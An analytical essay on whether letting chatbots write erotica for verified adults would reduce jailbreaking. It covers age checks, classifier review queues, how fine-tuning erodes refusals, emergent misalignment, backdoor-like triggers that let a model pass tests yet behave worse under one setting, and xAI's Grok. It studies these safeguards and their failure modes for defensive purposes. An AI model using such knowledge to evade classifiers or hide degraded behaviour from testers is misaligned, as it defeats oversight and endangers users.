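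Jailbreaking would fall if minors got access to adult accounts, because they would no longer need to jailbreak. The provider could easily mistake this for the benefit it hoped for, since its records would look the same whether a verified 40-year-old or a 15-year-old using that person's account had stopped sending jailbreaks. The provider would need to estimate how many minors were using adult mode before counting any fall as a benefit.

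Premise 3 is that fewer people would seek forbidden material, but minors who evade the age check still want something the rules forbid them. They are just evading the age check instead of the model's refusals. They may also share what works, as jailbreakers do, and people can lend or sell verified accounts.

If minors found age checks easier to fool than a model's refusals, they might stop using and improving general-purpose jailbreaks, which could help the provider's safeguards against serious harms. Fooling an age check gets a teenager only erotica, whereas a prompt that switches off all of a model's refusals may also help someone who wants a weapon. But this benefit would depend on minors getting adult content, which is exactly what age checks are supposed to prevent, and few providers would want to defend that tradeoff in public.

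Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version lose more than erotica, because it also limits graphic violence and romantic or violent role-play. A novelist whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager may have trouble getting help with an ordinary murder scene. Adults who refuse to verify their age could turn to jailbreaking for material that other adults can simply request. If only one in fifty of the 11 million in the earlier example refused, 220,000 more people would have a reason to jailbreak.

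OpenAI already restricts some adults by mistake, since it restricts accounts by predicted age whether or not it has an adult mode. An adult mode would probably increase the number of these mistakes. Accepting a minor as an adult is more serious if adults can get erotica, so a cautious provider would have reason to lower its threshold for restricting accounts. The extra jailbreaking by the additional adults restricted would belong in *N*, the new attempts that result from permitting adult content.

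A provider could avoid some of this by leaving the threshold for the teenage version where it is and requiring a document or a strict face check only from people who ask for erotica. It would misclassify no more adults as minors than before, and minors whom age prediction missed would still face a second check. The app code suggests that OpenAI was planning something like this. The design is probably the safest for minors, but it depends on adults being willing to verify their age, and the traffic figures from Britain and Louisiana suggest that many would refuse.

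## Whether safeguards could then concentrate on serious harms

Premise 4 of the argument is that a provider would put the effort it saved on erotica into safeguards against child sexual abuse, weapons and cyberattacks. This can only work if erotic jailbreaking uses up something those safeguards need, which could be reviewers' time, room to tighten classifier thresholds, training effort or users' respect for refusals.

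### What a provider might save

According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company's human experts review possible child abuse only after a classifier flags it. Fewer flags should therefore leave them more time for each one, but nobody outside the company knows how many of the flags are for lawful erotica. If a provider refuses love scenes automatically, without showing them to a reviewer, permitting them saves reviewers no time. Reviewers also can't easily switch subjects, because training in recognising child sexual abuse doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a question about a virus is dangerous.

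There is better evidence that false alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. As in age prediction, lowering the threshold catches more of what the provider is looking for but also causes more false alarms, so a provider could set a lower threshold if its reviewers had spare time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against weapons-related jailbreaks, reports that an earlier system refused 0.38 per cent of production traffic and added 23 per cent to computing costs, which made it hard to use in practice. However, that system's false alarms presumably came mostly from harmless science questions, and permitting erotica wouldn't have removed those.

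Permitting adult content probably wouldn't save much training effort. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI would want to find whether or not it allowed erotica. An adult mode would also need its own training, and OpenAI's engineers found it hard to get a model to write erotica without producing illegal scenarios.

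People might take a provider's refusals more seriously if it refused only dangerous requests. A user who has seen ChatGPT refuse an innocent love scene may treat a refusal about explosives as just another obstacle to get around. This is plausible, but no published study appears to have measured it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that refusing harmless questions frustrates users, but frustrated users don't necessarily become more willing to misuse a model.

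### A review queue in numbers

Suppose that a provider's classifiers send reviewers 10,000 flagged conversations a day. (The numbers here are invented.) Of these, 8,000 are adult content, 1,900 are other false alarms and 100 are serious, so 1 per cent of the flags are serious. If the provider permits adult content and stops flagging it, 2,000 flags remain and 5 per cent are serious.

But the provider now has to check the permitted conversations for content that is always prohibited. If there are 100,000 of these conversations a day and the check wrongly flags 2 per cent, reviewers get another 2,000 false alarms a day.

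| Case (all numbers invented) | Flags a day | Serious cases | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content banned | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| Adult content permitted and never checked | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Permitted, with 100,000 conversations checked | 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% |
| Permitted, with 400,000 conversations checked | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, 400,000 permitted conversations produce 8,000 new false alarms, as many as the flags that permission removed, cancelling the gain. This is a ratio of 50 permitted conversations for every flag removed. A popular adult mode could easily exceed that ratio, because it would attract people who had never tried to get erotica from the chatbot.

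A more accurate check would help a great deal. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers work in two stages. The first uses the model's internal computations to screen every exchange with very little extra computation, and the second, a stronger classifier, examines only what the first flags. Because the first stage passes suspicious exchanges on instead of refusing them, it can be overcautious without annoying users. Anthropic reports that over a month of real traffic the system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, and that it adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. An adult mode could use the same design. If a second check cleared nine tenths of the 2,000 new false alarms without losing any serious cases, 2,200 flags would remain, of which 4.5 per cent would be serious.

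Replacing the 2 per cent in the example with 0.05 per cent would be a mistake, though. A weapons classifier can easily clear most queries because they have nothing to do with weapons. A check on an adult mode would have far fewer easy cases, because any conversation in that mode may be sexual.

The share of flags that are serious is also an imperfect measure of reviewers' workload. A reviewer might dismiss an obvious love scene between adults in one minute, but need four to work out how old a character is supposed to be. At those speeds, the 2,000 new flags would take as long to review as the 8,000 old ones, about 133 hours a day.

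The share of flags that are serious cases can rise because abuse has increased. If one in a thousand of the 100,000 permitted conversations contained prohibited content, and the check caught all of it, reviewers would find 200 serious cases among about 4,100 flags, or nearly 5 per cent. The queue would look almost as efficient as it did with no checks, but only because there was twice as much abuse to find.

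A provider could get most of the gain while keeping its ban. It would run the same check on the 8,000 adult flags, refuse the lawful erotica automatically and send reviewers only the flags that the check picked out. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, the check would wrongly send reviewers 160 of the 8,000. Reviewers would then have 2,160 flags in total, and 4.6 per cent of them would be serious, compared with 2.5 per cent when the provider permits adult content and checks 100,000 conversations. People would keep jailbreaking for erotica, but their attempts would no longer take up much of the reviewers' time.

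### A broad ban or a fine line

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, made the case for a broad ban in Business Insider's (2025) investigation of xAI. She said a company that doesn't draw "a hard line at anything unpleasant" will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

A classifier enforcing a broad ban only has to recognise sexual content. In an adult mode, it also has to establish whether every character is an adult and whether any of them is a real person, and stories are often vague about both. Misjudging a character's age also matters more in an adult mode, because the model could then write sexual content about a child, whereas under a broad ban the provider would refuse the story anyway.

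Anthropic faced a similar choice over biology in 2026, when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and passed to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company knew that the broad block would frustrate people with legitimate questions. It deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to be cautious, and says they triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average at launch.

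Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology queries were going to the weaker model. The classifier still blocked professional research in fields such as virology, along with some requests that were very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

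A provider that does the work can replace a crude rule with a better one fairly quickly. But many cases in biology are easy to tell apart, such as a patient asking about a blood test and somebody designing a pathogen. Erotic stories can be harder to separate, because two may be almost identical except for a character's age. An adult mode would therefore need its own safety margin, which would block some lawful stories, as AI Dungeon's filter did.

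Anthropic's change could also help test whether people respect refusals more when there are fewer of them. If they do, attempts to get around the biology safeguards should have fallen after August. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison.

A good reply to Pfefferkorn's point is that a broad ban hides serious cases among harmless ones. OpenAI has caught users trying to draw its models into sexual role-play while uploading images of child abuse as part of the story. Others asked for fiction that put minors in abusive situations. Under a broad ban, these users and those who want an ordinary love scene all break the same rule against sexual content, and all have a reason to disguise their requests. If adults could ask openly for lawful sexual content, a disguised request would be much stronger evidence of something worse.

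However, a ban on adult content hides serious cases only if the provider treats all sexual violations the same way. In 2025, OpenAI was already looking for child abuse material separately. It compared uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images and used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find new ones. A newly written story has no fingerprint to match, so the argument that a ban hides serious cases is more convincing for text than for images. OpenAI's planned adult mode was for text only.

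### Shared and dedicated safeguards

Permitting adult content could do more for weapons and cyber safeguards that also have to deal with erotica. Trained refusals are one such safeguard, because a jailbreak written for erotica, like the most popular one in WildChat, may disable many of them at once.

A dedicated classifier checks for one kind of danger, regardless of what the model will write. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get a love scene hasn't bypassed its weapons classifier, because a love scene contains nothing for that classifier to block. If they then ask for help with a weapon, the classifier could still stop them.

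Anthropic and OpenAI both use dedicated classifiers. Anthropic says it runs automated checks on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and sends requests in certain areas to another model. Its cyber classifiers sort requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing known bugs. In its guide to these safeguards, Anthropic explains that widening the safety margin catches more harmful requests but causes more false alarms, and that it set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The cyber classifiers don't cover topics such as fraud, but separate classifiers cover some of these.

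OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers that run alongside the model and later detection of misuse. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse. NeuralTrust describes another part of the same system, in which a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a model trained to reason about safety rules then determines whether to block the answer. ChatGPT's extra safeguard against graphic erotica is presumably separate, so an adult mode could relax it without changing the cyber and biology checks.

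With this arrangement, permitting erotica would do little to help the safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. A biology classifier shouldn't be flagging love scenes, so permitting them wouldn't reduce the number of conversations it flags. Providers can also strengthen these safeguards directly. Anthropic's first weapons classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In 198,000 attempts against the newer system, over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better classifiers and doesn't mention permitting more sexual content.

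Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which helps show when an erotic jailbreak should worry a provider. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack requires and how easy the jailbreak is to find. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, Anthropic assigns the lowest rating without considering the other factors. A jailbreak that produced only erotica would therefore get the lowest rating, however many people used it. But if it also produced working cyberattacks, it would get the maximum score for being easy to find, because people looking for erotica had already shared it publicly.

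Permitting adult content could therefore still make it slightly harder to misuse models for weapons and cyberattacks, by reducing the number of general-purpose jailbreaks in circulation. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one part of a broader set of safeguards, and a provider is better protected if an attacker has to defeat all of them. The benefit would be larger for a company that relied on trained refusals alone, since it would have nothing else to stop attackers from reusing a jailbreak developed for erotica.

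Child sexual abuse is different, because the safeguards against it have to examine sexual conversations. Permitting adult content could save reviewers more time on this than on any other serious harm, but it could also create the most extra work.

### OpenAI's tools of November 2026

OpenAI strengthened its child-safety safeguards on 16 November 2026, eight months after shelving adult mode. The main new tool is an image classifier for child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. OpenAI developed the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material.

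OpenAI estimated from images uploaded by users that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Images flagged by the new classifier were about twice as likely to show abuse. That fits the estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52 flags instead of 100 makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. With a similar improvement, the invented review queue would shrink from 10,000 flags to 5,200 and its serious share would rise from 1 to 1.9 per cent, with adult content still banned.

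Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) attributes the 48 per cent figure to tests by partner companies, but the partners measured other things. Reviewers at the AI company fal confirmed that 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children.

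The average also obscures a serious racial gap in detection. OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61 per cent of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. They praise OpenAI for disclosing the gap and note that makers of competing classifiers don't publish comparable figures.

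A provider with spare reviewers could put them to good use by lowering the classifier's threshold, which should catch some of the images it now misses, and having them sort through the additional false alarms. Providers need human reviewers to use the classifier anyway. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), organisations that want to use it must have a way to review what it flags and report abuse to NCMEC.

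OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult unsafe requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. Together with the image classifier, this is good evidence that a provider can make its safeguards more precise without permitting adult content, though permitting it might still help. A text-only adult mode would need to distinguish written erotica from written abuse, which an image classifier can't do.

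ChatGPT also now interrupts people who try to find child abuse material with a warning that explains the consequences and suggests where to get help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, and people who keep trying may lose their accounts or be reported to the authorities, Newsroom America reports.

A false alarm from this system is much worse for the user than an ordinary refusal. In the invented example with 100,000 permitted conversations, the check wrongly flagged 2,000 a day. If ChatGPT responded to each flag with the same warning and suspension, it would accuse up to 2,000 adults a day of seeking child abuse material after they had proved their age to write something lawful. Many would probably not use the permitted route again.

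## Whether training a model to write erotica weakens its other refusals

Training a model to write erotica for an adult mode could also make it more willing to help with weapons or child abuse, because its refusals all depend on the same set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This could weaken the model's trained refusals, but dedicated classifiers would keep working as before.

### What OpenAI's engineers reportedly found

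The most direct evidence is that OpenAI's engineers had trouble retraining models for adult mode after teaching them to avoid sexual content. They struggled to remove illegal material, including incest and bestiality. Engadget attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Outlets that relayed the Financial Times report disagree about where the forbidden material appeared. According to The Next Web, it appeared in the models' output after engineers trained them on datasets with sexual content. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* places the problem in the training material, from which OpenAI couldn't reliably remove illegal content. Business Today also describes it as a problem with datasets.

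If the training data contained stories about incest, the model was only imitating them, and cleaner data might have fixed the problem. Otherwise, training on permitted material had made the model produce forbidden material, which would be much harder to fix. The press accounts don't say what data OpenAI used, how often the forbidden material appeared or what fixes the engineers tried. They also don't mention weapons or malware, so even The Next Web's version only describes a spread from one kind of sexual content to another.

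Writing a policy on which sexual content to keep is probably easier than applying it. *SHARD* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reframe unsafe requests, includes a policy that keeps consensual scenes between adults and removes incest, bestiality, coercion and invented scenes about real people. A provider could screen its training stories against a similar policy, but it would need a classifier that could do this accurately for a very large number of stories.

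### Fine-tuning can erode refusals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless, and researchers have repeatedly found the same thing since.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a dataset in which Meta's classifier Llama Guard flagged no examples as harmful. Models fine-tuned on the dataset still became less safe on separate tests of harmful requests. The researchers ran each fine-tuning only once, so chance could account for some of the differences between datasets. But the result suggests that a provider can't rule out damage just by checking that its training stories are harmless.

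Training on harmful examples can also weaken refusals well outside the subject of the examples. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested whether a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, would write malicious code after being fine-tuned on one of three harmful datasets of 300 examples each. The dataset of general harmful instructions weakened its refusals more than the datasets about code did, on all three tests. Similarly, Kabir and Tiganj's *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that models trained to comply with one category of harmful request also complied with almost every other category tested.

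Erotica about consenting adults isn't harmful in the way those datasets were. But if a model has learned to refuse erotica along with malware, learning to write erotica may weaken its other refusals in a similar way. The effect may depend on whether earlier training taught the model to refuse the material, rather than on whether people consider it harmful. No published study seems to have tested this by training a model on such erotica and measuring its refusals in other categories.

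These studies also overstate the danger for a careful provider. They mostly fine-tune a finished model on the new data and then check what has broken, whereas a provider can include examples of dangerous requests and proper refusals in the same training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* recommends that whoever runs the training add such examples whatever else the data contains.

### Emergent misalignment

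A model trained on something narrow can also start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Two of that study's findings are encouraging for an adult mode. The models did not behave like jailbroken ones, which accept harmful requests, so emergent misalignment isn't the same as losing refusals. And when the researchers added a harmless motive to the data, such as needing flawed code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. An adult who openly asks for a love scene also has a harmless motive, so training on such requests might not teach the model that it is doing anything wrong.

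*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, points to the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields, and separately on good advice in the same fields. Only the bad advice caused broad misalignment, and bad advice in any one field was enough. Data written by people, as much of the erotica used for training would be, caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

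Training a model on bad material can make it much more misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent. Further training worked better for OpenAI, which fully suppressed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code with 200 harmless examples.

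The closest published experiments used crude or unusual but harmless material rather than erotica. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports fine-tuning one model on scatological preferences and another on aesthetic ones. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 150 times and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers.

| Training data | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers | Misaligned share |
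|---|---|---|---|
| Scatological preferences | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |
| Aesthetic preferences | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |

These rates are comparable to the 4.01 per cent that other researchers reported after training on deliberately misaligned code. The aesthetic preferences produced the higher rate, so crudeness can't be the whole explanation. Training a model on material that is merely unlike its normal writing may be enough to disturb its behaviour somewhat, and erotica would be very unlike what ChatGPT normally writes.

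But the graders may share the models' bias against crude language. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* found that models asked to judge sweary answers on their content alone still marked them down for tone. Training on profanity did change the fine-tuned model's behavior broadly, though in a different way from training on insecure code. A model fine-tuned on erotica might likewise get poor marks for flirting in response to a tax question, even though that would be a product flaw rather than a danger.

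A research group could run the missing experiment cheaply by fine-tuning three copies of an open model, one on consensual adult fiction, another on ordinary fiction of the same length and style, and a third on adult fiction with a small amount of forbidden material left in. Comparing the first two copies would show whether permitted erotica weakens refusals about weapons or child abuse more than other fiction does. The third would show how clean the data has to be, which might explain what OpenAI's engineers saw.

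### One refusal mechanism or several

Another way to predict the effect is to look at how models produce refusals. A model represents a request internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers average these numbers over requests the model refuses and over requests it answers, and call the difference between the two averages a direction.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that suppressing one direction in models' internal activations stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. If every refusal depended on that direction, training that weakened it to allow erotica would also weaken refusals about weapons.

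*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that refusal occupies a region with up to five dimensions in the models tested, so no single direction captures all of it.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime, hate speech and requests the model can't carry out. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs of directions scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests.

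When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the model largely stopped refusing on safety and content-policy grounds, but it still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. This suggests that refusals on moral or policy grounds are closely linked to one another. A refusal to write erotica is presumably one of them, so training a model to write erotica for an adult mode could weaken the others.

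*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026) is more encouraging. It describes two refusal directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT that are about 75 degrees apart, so mostly independent. The researchers selectively reduced refusals in one category by removing small groups of features aligned with its direction. This is a finer intervention than suppressing a whole direction, which may explain why the effects were more contained. But the study covers only two categories in one fairly small model, and fine-tuning on thousands of stories might be much less precise.

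Two studies included adult content specifically. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined seven categories, including adult content and child abuse. It found that some features behind refusals appeared in more than one category. These shared features often corresponded to broad ideas such as violence, legal terms or consequences.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how models write harmful answers once their refusals have been bypassed. They looked for parameters that mattered for harmful answers but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing between 0.0005 and 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters greatly reduced its harmful output while leaving most other abilities intact. Parameters identified from malware examples alone also mattered for hate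 speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content.

This is the best evidence that a model's sexual and dangerous output share something internally. But Orgad and colleagues removed an ability, and the effects of adding one may not spread in the same way. Their adult requests also came from a benchmark of harmful requests and may not resemble a request for an ordinary love scene.

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful abilities were much more clearly separated from ordinary ones in models that had been through safety training. They suspect that training models to refuse groups the harmful abilities together. If they are right, adult content may be grouped with malware partly because developers taught models to refuse both. A provider that permitted erotica from the start of safety training might then weaken the model's other refusals less than one that retrained a finished model,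 as OpenAI's engineers apparently tried to do. This is speculative, but someone could test it by training two copies of a small model, one each way.

### What happened to OpenAI's test scores

OpenAI's released models have differed in how readily they wrote sexual text, and its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model, include test scores for other categories.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (11 December 2025) reports that in internal tests, GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers without long reasoning, refused fewer requests for sexualised text than before. OpenAI wrote that its testing suggested this change did not affect how the model handled other forbidden sexual content or content involving minors.

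The scores in the same card are less reassuring. Each score is the share of difficult test conversations in which a model didn't break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden sexual content | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.957 | 0.935 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.853 | 0.827 |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 |
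| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| Known jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 |

The score for sexual content rose slightly even though the model refused sexual text less often, presumably because the test counts only output that OpenAI forbids. The scores for hate, harassment and resistance to known jailbreaks fell by much more than the sexual content score rose. OpenAI attributed some of the jailbreak failures to grading errors and the rest to weaker performance on some illicit requests.

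The card can't establish that the looser attitude to sexual text caused these falls. OpenAI changed many things between the two models and didn't report which differences were statistically significant. When OpenAI retested both models for a later card, GPT-5.2 Instant did better than GPT-5.1 Instant on violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, reversing the earlier result. GPT-5.2 Instant still did worse on hate, and slightly worse on sexual content involving minors.

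The next Instant model shows more clearly that a model can get worse at refusing sexual requests while getting better at refusing help with crime. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the score for sexual content fell from 0.926 to 0.866, which OpenAI called a regression, while the score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose from 0.832 to 0.921 and the score for biology stayed at 1. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the model did not support adult content, so the fall wasn't an early form of adult mode.

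Sexual content involving minors seems to be much more closely tied to sexual content in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows both scores falling between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, from 0.940 to 0.806 for sexual content and from 0.908 to 0.810 for content involving minors. In August, OpenAI published scores for six versions of its models, measured in the same way:

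| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors | Nonviolent illicit behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 | 0.939 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.914 | 0.922 | 0.997 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.990 |

The two sexual scores never differ by more than about 0.03, and their correlation across the six versions is 0.97. The score for nonviolent illicit behaviour varied much less, and it improved in GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol while the score for sexual content fell.

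Six versions is a very small sample, and OpenAI may have tightened or relaxed its training on both kinds of sexual content together. The score for gore also dropped sharply in GPT-5.5 Instant and recovered in the May update, so the change may have affected graphic material generally. OpenAI has not disclosed training any of these models to produce erotica. But the pattern fits the reports about adult mode, which described problems with other sexual material. A provider planning to permit erotica should probably worry more about the model's refusals on child abuse than on weapons.

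### Permission that depends on the account

OpenAI could train a model to write erotica only when the provider has told it that the user is a verified adult.

The best evidence that one model can apply different rules to different accounts comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and built the limits for under-18s into the model's later training.

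In both of those cases the model becomes stricter for some people, whereas an adult mode would make it more permissive, which would give users a reason to falsely claim to be verified adults. A provider would need to put the user's status in the system message, the instructions the model receives before the user's input, and train the model to ignore contrary claims. Astra seems well suited to this, since it withstood 99.99 per cent of OpenAI's automated attempts to make it disregard higher-priority instructions, although people who wanted erotica might think of attacks that the automated ones didn't include.

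Researchers have also tried to separate refusals by subject. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) proposed adjusting a model's internal activity only when a request matches a chosen condition, and used sexual content as one of five categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* cites newer work that fine-tuned a model to label its refusals by category, which let researchers control each category separately. With a method like this, a provider might relax a model's refusals of erotica for verified adults while leaving its other refusals unchanged.

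OpenAI has already made one large change to how its models refuse requests, and it didn't make them less safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model based on whether its answers are safe, instead of teaching it to refuse or comply based on the request. A GPT-5 model trained this way was more helpful than the older o3 and safer in every category reported, including harmful sexual content. Judging the answer suits erotica well because an innocent request can lead to a forbidden story, especially in a long role-play, though this training didn't teach the model to write erotica.

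Even if a model is trained to write erotica only when an adult setting is on, its other refusals might weaken under that setting. Betley and colleagues also trained models with backdoors, which showed misalignment only when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. An adult setting could accidentally work like that trigger, so that the model passes every test under its ordinary settings but behaves worse for verified adults. A provider would need to repeat its tests on weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse with the setting on, including in long sexual conversations.

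A provider could also build a separate model for verified adults, so that any weakening would affect only that model and not its main one. But someone looking for help with a weapon could verify their age and get it from the adult model, unless the dedicated classifiers also covered that model or fear of being identified deterred them.

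## What happened when xAI permitted sexual content

Unlike OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI permitted sexual content. It began allowing sexual conversations, images and video on its chatbot Grok in the summer of 2025, and Grok is the largest real example of a chatbot that permits such content. Nobody appears to have published a count of jailbreak attempts on Grok from before and after the change, so we can't tell from this case whether permission reduces jailbreaking. But journalists, regulators and campaigners have documented what users asked for next, and how xAI changed as it loosened its rules.

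### What xAI offered, and to whom

In July 2025, xAI released a set of companion characters. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman. In August, it added a "spicy" setting to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Business Insider also described a chatbot with "sexy" and "unhinged" modes.

Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin obtained xAI's instructions for Ani for their Washington Post article, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI told the character to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and to be sexually forward. It told other companions to create a connection that would leave users wanting more. A character like this can start sexual conversations with people who weren't looking for erotica and had never thought of jailbreaking, and some of them may later want something forbidden.

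In January 2026, Musk said that Grok's American users who turned on the adult setting could get "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". On 12 March, he wrote on X, "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", as Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* reports. R is the American rating for films that people under 17 may see only with an adult, and Altman had compared his own plan to it. The rule is hard to apply to a single image because film raters judge a whole film, so users have to request an image to find out whether Grok will make it.

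SpaceX has since bought xAI, and Grok's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, forbids users to sexualise children, to undress real people in images or to jailbreak the service. It doesn't forbid sexual material about fictional adults. As written, the policy is close to what supporters of the jailbreaking argument recommend.

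xAI's age check was much weaker than the verification the argument assumes. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), in force from April, allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use the service, with a parent's permission if they were under 18, and asked users to confirm that they were old enough. The terms also said that some features might produce "sexual situations". In a January risk assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok used sexually violent language even in its Kids Mode, and that without Kids Mode users could get all kinds of adult content with few restrictions.

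If permission reduces erotic jailbreaking, such a weak check would at least make the fall more likely to show up on Grok. Adults who dislike uploading a passport didn't have to, so *v*, the factor for adults who verify, would have been close to 1.

### How norms loosened inside the company

In September 2025, Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material in their work, including AI-generated material about the sexual abuse of children. Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* reports that one former worker remarked on how many people were "looking for that kind of thing".

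The interviews show that people kept seeking always-prohibited content from a service that permitted lawful sexual content. They don't establish whether such requests became more common after xAI released the companions, and 12 out of 30 is a share of workers, not of requests.

The Washington Post reported that in spring 2025, xAI sent a waiver to the team that helps shape Grok's answers, asking them to accept work with sexual and violent content. Human resources then told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material. xAI had originally advised people reviewing Grok's outputs to skip sexual content so that the model wouldn't learn to make it, but by summer it had changed that advice. One worker was told that labelling AI-generated nude images of people was fine. Another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations, and sometimes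 on depictions of sexual violence.

Meanwhile, Musk was promoting a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. Anyone whose work is judged by that number has a reason to keep a sexual conversation going. The interview question also selects for staff who don't mind the material and may be slower to object to it. This kind of spread happens through staff and their incentives rather than inside a model's parameters, so retraining the model wouldn't fix it. Most of these details come from former employees, some of them anonymous, and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

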